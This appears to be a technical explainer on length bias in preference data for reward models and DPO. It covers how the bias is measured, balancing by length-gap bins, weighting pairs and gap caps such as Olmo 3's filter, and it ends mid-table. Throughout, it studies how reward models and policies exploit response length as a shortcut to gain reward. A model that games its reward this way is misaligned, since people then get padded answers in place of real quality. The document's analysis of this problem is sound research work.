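# Length-balanced and length-matched preference data for reward model training

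## What is length bias in preference data, and how is it measured?

Length bias in preference data is a tendency for the preferred response in a pair to be the longer one. Developers collect these comparisons to teach language models which answers people want. If longer answers usually win, the model may learn to write at length even when the extra text doesn't help. Some researchers try to prevent this by discarding some comparisons, giving others less weight, or writing new ones until length no longer predicts which response won.

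Preference data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label may come from a person, a vote count on a website, or a language model. A pair's length gap is the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models process) in the chosen response minus the number in the rejected one. A pair is longer-chosen if its gap is positive and shorter-chosen if it is negative.

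### From pairs to a trained model

Most developers do not train the final model on the pairs directly. They first train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $R(x,y)$ that stands in for human judgement. The standard way to do this goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the two rewards into a probability that the chosen response $y^+$ beats the rejected response $y^-$:

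$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)} + e^{R(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big)$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response's reward is 2 higher, the loss falls to 0.13; if it is 2 lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared this loss with several alternatives in *Skywork-Reward* and found that the plain version consistently did best. The formula contains only the two rewards and the label, so the loss doesn't depend on why the chosen response won. If accurate responses and long responses both tend to win, a reward model can lower its loss by tracking accuracy, length or a mixture of the two, and length is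 much easier to detect.

The reward model then guides a second model, the policy, which is the language model that people will actually use. The policy usually starts as an SFT model, that is, a model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far, so that it in fact maximises

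$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where the second term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the SFT model, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving.

Best-of-N sampling is simpler and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of selection to build training data. For each instruction, they generate several candidates, score them with a reward model, and label the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. A length preference in one reward model can therefore pass into the next generation of preference pairs.

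Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, set out its loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss again with a different quantity in the place of the reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

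The numerator is the probability that the policy assigns to the response, the denominator is the probability under a fixed reference model (usually the SFT model), and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The "implicit reward" for a response rises as the policy makes it more probable relative to the reference model. With DPO, a length imbalance in the pairs affects the policy directly, and there is no separate reward model to test beforehand.

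### Data, reward model and policy

"Length bias" can refer to an imbalance in the data, a preference in the reward model, or an increase in the length of the policy's answers. Each needs its own measure, because one can occur without the others.

The usual measure of length bias in preference data is length heuristic accuracy, the share of pairs that one would label correctly by always choosing the longer response. A value of 50% means that longer and shorter responses win equally often overall.

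Length bias in a reward model is measured by the correlation between reward and response length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) computes the Pearson correlation between the lengths and rewards of eight responses to the same prompt, then averages it over prompts. A correlation pooled over all prompts would also reflect differences between the prompts, for instance if questions that call for long answers happen to be those that the policy answers well.

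To measure length bias in the policy, researchers compare the mean length of its responses with that of the SFT model's responses to the same prompts. The result depends on the training method as well as the reward. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty $\lambda$ in one setting, responses averaged 120 tokens instead of 230 with the same reward model.

### A small imbalance and a strong preference

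Singhal and colleagues applied all three measures to three datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama model as the base throughout. WebGPT has 19,600 human-labelled pairs of long-form answers to open-domain questions, and its responses average 169 tokens. Stack consists of technical questions from the StackExchange websites, each with two answers, and the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. The researchers used 100,000 of these pairs, with responses averaging 236 tokens. RLCD is a synthetic dataset of conversations, and they used its helpfulness subset of 40,000 pairs. A language model wrote both responses in each pair under different instructions, one of which might ask for an unhelpful output, and these instructions determine the label. The responses average 45 tokens.

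| Dataset | Label source | Length heuristic accuracy | Reward-length correlation (within prompt, Pearson) | Mean response, SFT model → PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens |
| RLCD | Generating instructions | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens |

The imbalances are modest. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would be wrong 44% of the time. Yet of the three reward models, the one trained on those pairs has the highest correlation between reward and length, and the policy trained against it more than doubled the length of its answers.

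This looks odd until one asks what a correlation measures. Take an artificial reward model that has access to nothing but length, so that $R = w \cdot \text{length}$, and suppose that every pair has the same absolute difference in length, $g$ tokens. If the longer response wins with frequency $p$, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest where $\sigma(wg) = p$, which gives

$$w = \frac{1}{g}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

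With WebGPT's 55.7%, the longer response earns a lead of about 0.23, which is small. But the correlation between length and reward is exactly 1, and it would be exactly 1 at 51% too, since correlation ignores the size of $w$ and registers only how consistently reward rises with length. Best-of-N sampling ignores the size as well: with such a reward model it would return the longest response every time. (PPO is less indifferent, because a small reward has to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the SFT model.)

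Real reward models also learn features other than length, which pull the correlation below 1. A high correlation can therefore mean that the length preference is large or that the model has learned little else. The second explanation seems to fit WebGPT better, since its reward model labelled only 61.5% of evaluation pairs correctly, not far above the length heuristic. The models for Stack and RLCD reached 70% and 80%, and the RLCD result shows that good accuracy and a strong length correlation can coexist. Three datasets are too few to establish how imbalance and correlation are related, and the two do not rise in the same order across these three. The results do show that a length heuristic accuracy in the high fifties does not guarantee a reward model that is nearly neutral about length.

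Longer responses also account for much of the reward the policy gained. Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into buckets of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each bucket, where responses are similar in length. These within-bucket gains made up 2.0% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The WebGPT figure needs caution because SFT and PPO responses there hardly overlap in length. With the stronger penalty, which brings their lengths closer together, the share was 15.1%. The Stack figure probably overstates the role of factors other than length, because the SFT model's answers were already near the length limit and PPO had little room to gain reward by extending them.

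### Newer datasets

Later preference datasets differ in whether they favor longer or shorter responses. Many use language models to generate both the responses and the labels, and their developers report average lengths more often than length heuristic accuracy.

Tülu 3, an open recipe for training a chat model, uses preference pairs scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that its chosen responses average 443.9 tokens and its rejected ones 441.3, a difference of about half a percent. In three datasets of their own, which pair a small model's response (chosen) with an even smaller model's (rejected), the rejected responses are longer. In one of these datasets, chosen responses average 776.5 tokens and rejected ones 1,317.8. They suggest this is because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the maximum length.

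The preference data from Skywork, which many reward models use, also has longer rejected responses. Qi and colleagues report that chosen responses in the second version of the dataset average 2,057 tokens and rejected ones 2,337. These figures are probably characters, because Liu and colleagues, who built the dataset, counted an average of 527.2 tokens per response in the original version, and an English token is roughly four characters. Rejected responses are longer on average in either unit. The dataset's sources may help explain why. About 73% of the original pairs carry labels from another reward model, but some 8,500 come from OffsetBias, a collection designed to counter biases such as length bias, in which the rejected responses look well formed but contain deliberate errors. A further 6,700 come from a safety dataset that prefers refusing a harmful request to complying with it, and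 refusals tend to be short.

PiKa also shows some length bias. In a sample of 5,000 prompts with five candidates each, Yin and colleagues found that chosen responses were 7.5% longer than rejected ones (5,343 against 4,969 characters). The longest candidate was chosen for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and reward over the whole sample was 0.31. Yin and colleagues conclude that length is not the dominant factor in the labels, which seems right.

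Direct counts of how often the shorter or longer response wins are rarer. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) includes one for a pool called Human-155k, where the shorter response won in 40.3% of all pairs, counting length ties in the total, which is close to the figure for Stack. Later processing can easily overturn such a figure. Keeping only the tenth of pairs ranked highest by TracIn, a method for estimating the influence of single training examples, raised the share to 80.6%, while keeping a random tenth left it at 39.9%.

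### Why equal averages do not prove balance

Equal average lengths can hide a length bias. Suppose a dataset has ten pairs. In nine of them, the chosen response has 250 tokens and the rejected one has 200. In the tenth, the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 650, perhaps because the model that wrote it got stuck in a loop. Both sides average 245 tokens, but the longer response won nine times out of ten, so a reward model trained on these pairs could learn that longer is better. The near-equal averages in Tülu 3 could come from a balanced dataset or from one like this. Similarly, if a few runaway texts produce much of the length difference in Geng and colleagues' data, where small models wrote the long rejected responses, the chosen response could still be the longer one in a typical pair.

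*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a milder real case of length bias. Chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the probability of being chosen still rises slightly with length.

Length heuristic accuracy avoids this problem but can miss a bias that varies with the size of the length gap. For example, a dataset might contain 100 pairs whose responses differ by about 20 tokens, with the longer one chosen in 30, and another 100 that differ by about 200 tokens, with the longer one chosen in 70. The longer response wins exactly half the time overall, but a reward model could still learn to favour much longer answers. The term "length-balanced data" therefore has a stricter sense, in which the longer response is chosen as often as the shorter one at each size of length gap. The procedure that Singhal and colleagues use is in line with this condition,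 since it balances the data separately within each bin of length gaps.

### Shortcut or sign of quality

None of these measures shows whether the longer responses deserved to win. Annotators and models may use length as a visible shortcut in place of a harder judgement. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) describes clinical questions for which the winning answers were systematically longer, while preference was negatively associated with the criteria that mattered for safety. But a longer answer may also contain more of what the reader needs, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. They trained a policy with a reward that depended only on closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred its answers to those of the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The judges may share the bias, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of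 eight SFT responses produced longer texts and a win rate of only 48%.

In ordinary preference data, it is hard to tell whether judges prefer an answer for its length or its quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of assessing quality, the output designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. Human judges preferred it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then reversed the lengths and asked the annotators again, but they still could not isolate length bias because rewriting an answer to a new word count may also change its substance.

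## How is a preference dataset balanced by length, and how much data is lost?

The most direct way to balance a dataset by length is to discard pairs. If the longer response is chosen more often, researchers remove longer-chosen pairs until they are as common as shorter-chosen ones. They can do this once for the whole dataset, or separately for pairs with small, medium and large length gaps. Balancing each gap size separately usually discards more data, but only this version meets the strict definition of length-balanced data.

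### Balancing within bins

Singhal and colleagues calculate the difference in token count between the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, then sort the pairs into bins 10 tokens wide. They compare each bin with the bin for the opposite difference. If the chosen response is 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it is 20 tokens shorter, they subsample the longer-chosen pairs until the two counts match. If there are more shorter-chosen pairs, they subsample those instead. The remaining pairs keep their texts and labels, and the distribution of length differences becomes symmetric around zero.

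Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe a very similar method called "Bucket-Based Length Balancing", developed for the reward model behind ChatGLM, a chat service focused on Chinese. They took prompts from real uses of such a service and sorted them by intention so that each category had enough examples. A classifier filtered out prompts that were unclear or impossible to answer. Various chat models wrote the responses, and annotators compared two at a time for helpfulness and safety. Removing ties and cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) left 221,866 comparisons, with responses averaging 267.7 tokens. The paper gives this count in its account of data collection, so it probably describes the dataset before balancing.

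The balancing itself has three steps. For each pair, Hou and colleagues compute the absolute difference in tokens:

$$d = \big|\,\mathrm{len}(y^+) - \mathrm{len}(y^-)\,\big|$$

They put pairs with similar values of $d$ into the same bucket. Within each bucket, they equalise the number of pairs in which the chosen response is longer and the number in which it is shorter. Because $d$ is unsigned, a pair whose chosen response is 20 tokens longer lands in the same bucket as one whose chosen response is 20 tokens shorter. Subsampling with the same bin edges would therefore give the same counts as Singhal and colleagues' procedure.

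Hou and colleagues do not say whether they discard the more common pairs or repeat the rarer ones, nor do they give the bucket width or the number of pairs that remained. They state that finer buckets reduce length bias more, but give no figures for this.

### The price in pairs

Even without those figures, one can work out what subsampling must cost. Suppose that bin $b$ contains $L_b$ longer-chosen and $S_b$ shorter-chosen pairs. Balancing keeps as many of each as the smaller count allows, so the total number kept is

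$$K = 2\sum_b \min(L_b, S_b) = N - \sum_b |L_b - S_b|$$

where $N$ is the original number of pairs. (This leaves out pairs of exactly equal length, which need no balancing.) The right-hand side shows that imbalances in opposite directions do not cancel. A surplus of 50 longer-chosen pairs in one bin and a surplus of 50 shorter-chosen pairs in another together cost 100 pairs, even though the overall counts are equal.

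The sum of the smaller counts can't exceed the smaller of the two overall counts. If $p$ is the length heuristic accuracy, it follows that

$$\frac{K}{N} \le 2\min(p,\, 1-p)$$

This gives an upper limit on the share of pairs that balancing can keep in any dataset whose length heuristic accuracy is known. For the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues use, the limits are about 89% for WebGPT, 81% for Stack and 74% for RLCD. If their reward model training sets are as imbalanced as the full datasets, balancing removes at least 2,050 of roughly 18,000 pairs from WebGPT, 19,200 of roughly 100,000 from Stack and 10,500 of roughly 40,000 from RLCD. The actual losses are larger if shorter responses win more often in some bins. Singhal and colleagues do not report how many pairs they kept, which makes the accuracy of the balanced models harder to interpret.

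For ChatGLM, neither the size of the length imbalance nor the number of pairs lost to balancing is known. If longer responses won 60% of those 221,866 comparisons, balancing would discard at least 44,000 human judgements. Discarding pairs also shortens training, but that makes up for little of the lost work if people had to read and compare the responses.

Some datasets need little balancing, while others would lose most of their pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes the length gaps in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, as almost unbiased. It also examines a dataset that a DPO-trained model generated and labeled using its own implicit rewards, in which the chosen response was longer by 1,031 on average. The number of pairs lost to balancing would depend on how often the longer response was chosen, which an average gap does not show.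 If longer responses won 85% of the pairs, for example, subsampling to an even split could keep at most 30%.

The researchers avoided that loss by changing the labels. They subtracted a penalty proportional to length from each response's implicit reward before labeling the responses chosen or rejected, and they set the size of the penalty so that the average gap fell to −21. Relabeling is easy when a model supplies the labels, because it can score the responses again under a new rule. With human labels, researchers would have to overrule the annotators or ask them again.

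### A dataset of 1,000 pairs

An invented example shows why researchers might accept losing more data to balance each bin. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, divided into bins with small, medium and large length gaps. The longer response is preferred in 600 of the pairs overall, but in slightly less than half of those with small gaps and 71% of those with large gaps.

| Gap size | Original pairs (longer-chosen / shorter-chosen) | After balancing overall counts | After balancing each bin |
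|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 140 / 160 | 93 / 160 | 140 / 140 |
| Medium | 190 / 130 | 127 / 130 | 130 / 130 |
| Large | 270 / 110 | 180 / 110 | 110 / 110 |
| Total | 600 / 400 | 400 / 400 | 380 / 380 |

Balancing only the overall counts means discarding 200 of the 600 longer-chosen pairs at random, so each bin loses about a third of its longer-chosen pairs. The length heuristic is then exactly 50% accurate on the remaining 800 pairs. But longer responses still win 62% of the pairs with large gaps, and shorter responses win 63% of those with small gaps, up from 53%.

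A reward model can still reduce its loss by using length in these 800 pairs. The artificial reward model $R = w \cdot \text{length}$ again starts at $w = 0$. If $g$ is the chosen response's length minus the rejected response's, the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(wg)$, and its slope at $w = 0$ is $-g/2$. Averaged over the dataset, the slope is minus half the mean gap, so training increases $w$ whenever the mean gap is positive. If small, medium and large gaps are 20, 80 and 250 tokens, the chosen response is about 20 tokens longer on average in the 800 pairs. The model therefore learns to prefer longer responses, even though the longer response is chosen in only half the pairs.

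Balancing each bin brings the mean gap to zero (as long as all gaps in a bin are the same size) and keeps 760 pairs. That is only 40 fewer than balancing the overall counts, but most of the lost pairs have large gaps. The small-gap bin loses 20 of its 300 pairs, the medium-gap bin 60 of 320, and the large-gap bin 160 of 380, or 42%. Large-gap pairs fall from 38% of the dataset to 29%. The reward model therefore trains on fewer comparisons between responses of very different lengths, which it may need if a policy later starts to write much longer answers.

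### Sampling at a set ratio

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, decide in advance what proportion of pairs should have a chosen response that is longer or shorter than the rejected one, and sample accordingly. Their data comes from UltraFeedback (63,452 pairs) and HelpSteer (18,010 pairs), and each label refers to a single aspect of quality, such as truthfulness or helpfulness. They train a small reward model to judge every aspect and use it to estimate whether the other aspects support each pair's label. They keep the pairs with the strongest agreement and train the policy on them with DPO. They balance the small reward model's training data because a model that preferred long responses would also favour pairs with longer chosen responses during selection.

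For each aspect, they divide the pairs into two groups. One group contains the longer-chosen pairs along with any ties in length, and the other contains the shorter-chosen pairs. Let $f^+$ and $f^-$ be the shares of these groups. The adjusted share of the first group is

$$\hat f^+ = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau} + e^{f^-/\tau}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{f^+ - f^-}{\tau}\right)$$

and $\hat f^- = 1 - \hat f^+$. The parameter $\tau$, which they call the balance temperature, determines how close the result comes to an even split. A very large $\tau$ gives almost exactly 50%. But the formula does not reduce the imbalance at every setting. If 60% of the pairs are in the first group, $\tau = 1$ lowers its share to 55%, $\tau = 0.5$ leaves it at about 60%, and $\tau = 0.25$ raises it to 69%. For mild imbalances in general, the formula only helps if $\tau$ is above roughly one half. The implementation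 details that Zhang and colleagues list do not include $\tau$, so it is unclear how balanced their samples were.

They then draw a fraction $p_r$ of the data, divided between the two groups according to the adjusted shares. These shares must apply to the sample as a whole, because taking 15% of each group would leave the imbalance unchanged. In the main experiments $p_r$ is 30%, or about 19,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 5,400 from HelpSteer. An even split at this rate takes 15% of the dataset from each group, so balancing discards no additional pairs unless the smaller group makes up less than 15% of the dataset. The retention limit matters only when researchers want to use most of their data.

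As the 1,000-pair example shows, the method accounts for which response is longer but not by how much, so longer responses could still win most of the pairs with large length gaps even when the split is exactly even. Zhang and colleagues add a length penalty to the reward model's loss, which may compensate for some of this.

Their ablation removes the sampling and the penalty together. They train the small reward model on randomly sampled pairs with the ordinary loss, use it to select data, and compare the resulting policies with those from the full method on five sets of instructions. Across three versions of UltraFeedback and four sizes of selected subset, the full method scored higher in 9 of 12 cases, but no difference exceeded 0.05 on a scale where 1 means parity with a baseline model. Scores often varied by more than that between sets of instructions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that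 the judge gave longer answers higher scores. They report that the full method leads consistently on a length-adjusted win rate.

Another experiment removes only the penalty and apparently keeps the balanced sampling. Without the penalty, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, fell from 13.81% to 11.70% for a policy trained on UltraFeedback and from 7.55% to 6.91% for one trained on HelpSteer. The penalty therefore seems to improve on sampling alone. Zhang and colleagues do not report results with the penalty but without the sampling, so the contribution of the balanced data is unknown.

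Filtering preference pairs after balancing them can make the data unbalanced again. Zhang and colleagues balance the data for the small reward model, but the pairs that they finally select for the policy need not be balanced. Without length correction, the selection strongly favoured pairs in which the chosen response was much longer, and their full method favoured them less strongly. In Human-155k, pairs with a shorter chosen response were a minority before TracIn selection and a large majority after it. Researchers who want balanced training data should check the balance again after their last filter.

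### Weighting pairs instead of discarding them

Researchers can also keep every pair and multiply its loss by a weight. If a bin has $n_b = L_b + S_b$ pairs, suitable weights are

$$w_{\text{longer-chosen}} = \frac{n_b}{2L_b}, \qquad w_{\text{shorter-chosen}} = \frac{n_b}{2S_b}$$

In the large-gap bin of the example, each of the 270 longer-chosen pairs gets a weight of 0.70, and each of the 110 shorter-chosen pairs gets 1.73, so each group has a total weight of 190. The bin still counts for 380 pairs, so large gaps keep their original 38% share of the dataset.

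Weighting loses less information than subsampling, but it still loses some. A common measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise average. For weights $w_i$ it is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which simplifies to $4L_bS_b/n_b$ within a bin. In the large-gap bin, weighting gives an effective size of 313, while subsampling keeps 220 pairs. Over the whole example, the effective size is about 913, compared with 760 for subsampling. Weighting never does worse on this measure, because $4L_bS_b/n_b$ equals $2\min(L_b,S_b)$ multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2.

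The advantage of weighting over subsampling shrinks in absolute terms when a bin is very lopsided. With 99 longer-chosen pairs and one shorter-chosen pair, subsampling keeps 2 pairs and weighting gives an effective size of about 4. The single shorter-chosen pair gets a weight of 50, so if the annotator made a mistake or had an unusual reason for the preference, training amplifies that judgement fifty times. Limiting the weights reduces this risk but leaves some of the imbalance. Repeating the rarer pairs is similar to giving them large weights and carries the same risk.

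Drawing a new subsample for each pass through the data is a compromise. Over many passes, training would use nearly all the pairs, and on average this would have the same effect as giving the more common kinds of pair a lower weight. But reward models rarely train for that long. Singhal and colleagues usually stop after one or two passes, although some of their data interventions took longer to converge. In the example, a longer-chosen pair with a large gap has a 41% chance of being included in one draw and a 65% chance of being included in at least one of two.

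### How wide the bins should be

Hou and colleagues' claim that finer bins reduce the bias more makes sense, because chosen responses can still be longer on average within a balanced bin. Suppose a bin covers gaps from 100 to 199 tokens and has 50 longer-chosen pairs with gaps near 180 tokens and 50 shorter-chosen pairs with gaps near 120. The counts are equal, so balancing removes nothing, but the chosen responses are still about 30 tokens longer on average. Splitting the bin at 150 tokens puts the two groups in separate bins, where no pair has a counterpart, so balancing discards all 100.

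This is an extreme case of a general rule. Splitting a bin can never increase the number of pairs that subsampling keeps, because

$$\min(L_1, S_1) + \min(L_2, S_2) \le \min(L_1 + L_2,\; S_1 + S_2)$$

Narrow bins also lose more pairs to chance imbalances. In a dataset with no length bias, the longer response wins each comparison with a probability of one half. In a bin of 10,000 pairs, the number of wins for longer and shorter responses will still differ by about 80 on average, so balancing removes 0.8% of the pairs. The expected loss is 8% in a bin of 100 pairs and 25% in a bin of 10. A pair that is alone in its bin is always removed. Since very large length gaps are usually rare, using uniformly narrow bins can remove most of the pairs at the extremes even when they have no length bias.

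One way around this is to make the bins wider as the length gap grows, so that each contains a reasonable number of pairs. Bins for common gap sizes can stay narrow without losing many pairs, but those for rare sizes have to be wider and may retain some imbalance. Researchers can check for this by comparing the mean gap of longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs within each bin.

The right bin width also depends on how long the responses are. A 10-token bin is coarse for RLCD, where it covers more than a fifth of the average response length, but very fine for Stack, where it covers about 4%. Researchers could instead define the gap as a percentage of response length, but a dataset balanced in percentages may not be balanced in tokens.

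### Tokens or words

Singhal et al. and Hou et al. both measure length in tokens. This suits reward modelling well because policies generate tokens and researchers usually report policy length in tokens. However, the count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so a dataset balanced under one model's tokenizer can be slightly unbalanced under another's.

Words are easier for people to interpret than tokens. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) uses them in AdapAlpaca, a set of reference answers that GPT-4 wrote in five length ranges. The prompt to GPT-4 uses the term "token range" but gives the limits in words, which shows how easily the two are confused. Words are less practical for a dataset like ChatGLM's, because written Chinese has no spaces between them.

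The choice of unit can change which response counts as longer. Computer code, formulas and web addresses often take many tokens per word, so a 120-word answer that includes code may have more tokens than a 150-word answer in plain prose. If the code answer wins, the pair is longer-chosen in tokens but shorter-chosen in words. A technical dataset such as Stack could therefore be balanced in one unit and noticeably unbalanced in the other.

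### The whole dataset or each type of prompt

A dataset can be balanced by length overall even if longer responses are preferred for some prompts and shorter ones for others. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes a personal preference dataset in which chosen and rejected responses are similar in length on average, but the chosen ones are clearly longer in the category for AI professors. The researchers suggest that the labels reflect an assumption that professors want as much detail as possible.

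Balancing over the whole dataset does not remove length patterns that depend on the type of prompt. Suppose a bin contains 100 requests for explanations, of which the longer response wins 80, and 100 factual questions, of which it wins 20. The longer response wins 100 of the 200 pairs, so the bin is balanced. But a reward model takes the prompt as input, and it could learn to reward length for explanations and brevity for factual questions. That rule labels 80% of the pairs correctly without using the content of the responses. Balancing the two types separately would remove the pattern but keep only 80 of the 200 pairs.

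Removing this pattern is not obviously right, because a good explanation may need more space than a good answer to a factual question. If so, the pattern is part of what people want the reward model to learn. Balancing each type of prompt separately is easier to justify when length has no plausible connection with quality for that type, or when other evidence shows that annotators used length as a shortcut. Separate balancing also multiplies the number of bins, which increases the amount of data lost to chance. With 20 types of prompt and 30 ranges of length gap, 18,000 pairs would leave an average of 30 per bin.

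Zhang and colleagues balance each aspect of quality separately, and one of the five aspects in HelpSteer is verbosity. Verbosity labels are supposed to record something close to length, so an even mixture of longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs would hide much of what annotators meant by verbosity. The same mixture could be useful for correctness or coherence.

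## Which pairs are removed or down-weighted because length drives the label?

Balancing discards random pairs from whichever side of a bin has too many. Researchers can instead drop every pair whose length gap exceeds a limit, or estimate how strongly each pair teaches a model to favour length and remove or down-weight it accordingly.

### A cap on the length gap

A cap on the length gap leaves pairs that are close in length and limits the mean gap, but it does not make longer and shorter responses win equally often. If the longer response wins 80% of the pairs with gaps under 100 tokens, it still wins 80% of them after a 100-token cap.

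In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, with gaps of 20, 80 and 250 tokens, a cap at 100 tokens removes all 380 large-gap pairs and keeps 620, whereas balancing each bin keeps 760. The longer response still wins 53% of the capped pairs, but the mean gap (chosen minus rejected) falls from 44 tokens to 7. The artificial reward model $R = w \cdot \text{length}$ therefore starts training with only about a sixth of the pull towards longer responses.

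If training continues until the loss reaches its minimum, however, $w$ is 0.0036 per token on the full dataset and 0.0041 on the capped one. The slope is steeper on the capped data because a model that can use only length needs a larger reward per token to fit a given win rate over a smaller gap. That model would then give a response 500 tokens longer than its rival a reward lead of about 2, although no training pair had a gap above 80 tokens. So a cap makes the model learn a length preference more slowly, but with enough training it need not weaken the preference. This probably matters less in practice than in the example, since developers tend to stop after a pass or two over the data.

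Large length gaps may be especially harmful in DPO. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plots the DPO loss of 1,000 random pairs against their length gaps, and finds that the loss is large when the chosen response is longer and small when it is shorter. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient with respect to a pair's reward difference has magnitude $1 - \sigma(\text{difference})$. A pair that the model gets wrong by 2 therefore has about seven times the gradient of one that it gets right by 2. Longer-chosen pairs could dominate the updates even if shorter-chosen pairs were just as common.

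### Olmo 3's filter

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI and a cap they used in training the Instruct models. These models answer without first writing a long chain of reasoning, and the team wanted them to be brief. They go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The pairs are used for DPO, where the reward is only implicit, so any effect of the cap has to appear in the policy.

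Most of the pairs come from two sources. For the "delta-learning" pairs, Ettinger and colleagues follow Geng and colleagues in letting model size decide the label. Qwen3 32B writes the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B writes the rejected one. For the other source, a GPT model judges responses from several models, and the worst response becomes the rejected one. Both methods favour longer responses, because language-model judges tend to prefer them and larger models tend to write them. Before filtering, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the pairs. The 80th percentile of the difference was 538 tokens for the GPT-judged pairs and 564 for the delta-learning pairs. In Geng and colleagues' datasets, the rejected responses were longer on average, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on which models are paired.

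The filter limits the length difference between the chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues do not specify whether the limit also applies when the rejected response is the longer one. If it doesn't, the filter removes pairs only when the chosen response is much longer, and the policy could learn from the remaining data to be brief.

The filter covers only the chat subset and the multi-turn subset, where the two responses differ only in the last turn of a conversation. If "chat" means the prompts from WildChat and OpenAssistant, two collections of conversations, the filtered subsets supply about 41,000 of the 260,000 prompts, or 16%. Pairs about mathematics, code and safety keep their length gaps. This may be deliberate for mathematics, and is at least convenient, because Ettinger and colleagues find that longer outputs help with reasoning tasks. *Thinking Preference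 Optimization* (2025) describes data in which every chosen response is a long piece of reasoning and every rejected one is short. The developers want the model to learn partly from that length gap, and a tight cap would remove it.

A cap can also remove useful differences in quality. When Ettinger and colleagues first updated the models and the judge behind their GPT-judged pairs, the trained policy averaged 55.4 on a set of benchmarks, no better than the 55.5 with the previous generation's data. They suspect that the chosen and rejected responses had both become too good to differ much. Always including weak models among the candidates raised the average to 56.3, and using the worst response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. Geng and colleagues also found that larger quality differences gave larger gains, up to a plateau. If a 32-billion-parameter model beats a 0.6-billion-parameter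 model most clearly where it also writes much more, a cap on length discards some of the most useful pairs.

Which pairs are discarded may matter more than how many. Scores on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped rising at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 delta-learning pairs, and adding more either did not help or lowered them. Scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, were still rising at that point. A developer who has more pairs than DPO can benefit from can filter strictly, at least for chat.

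### What the cap did to the policy

Ettinger and colleagues chose the 100-token cutoff after testing several. They built a dataset for each cutoff, trained on it with various learning rates and dataset sizes, and kept the best checkpoint. To choose among these checkpoints, they compared performance with response length and tried the models out informally, which they call "vibe tests".

Length control made the policy's responses substantially shorter. It also lowered scores on benchmarks where longer answers help, particularly the competition math benchmarks AIME and MATH. In the informal trials, testers almost always preferred the model that gave shorter responses. Ettinger and colleagues describe this comparison without giving numbers, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost for a given reduction in length.

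The next stage produced a more surprising result. They ran reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one with a slightly lower score that testers liked better. The length-controlled start led to the stronger final model. Its scores also rose more steadily on most benchmarks, while runs from a higher-scoring checkpoint without length control tended to become unstable or deteriorate earlier. The released 7-billion-parameter model scored as follows at each stage:

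| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
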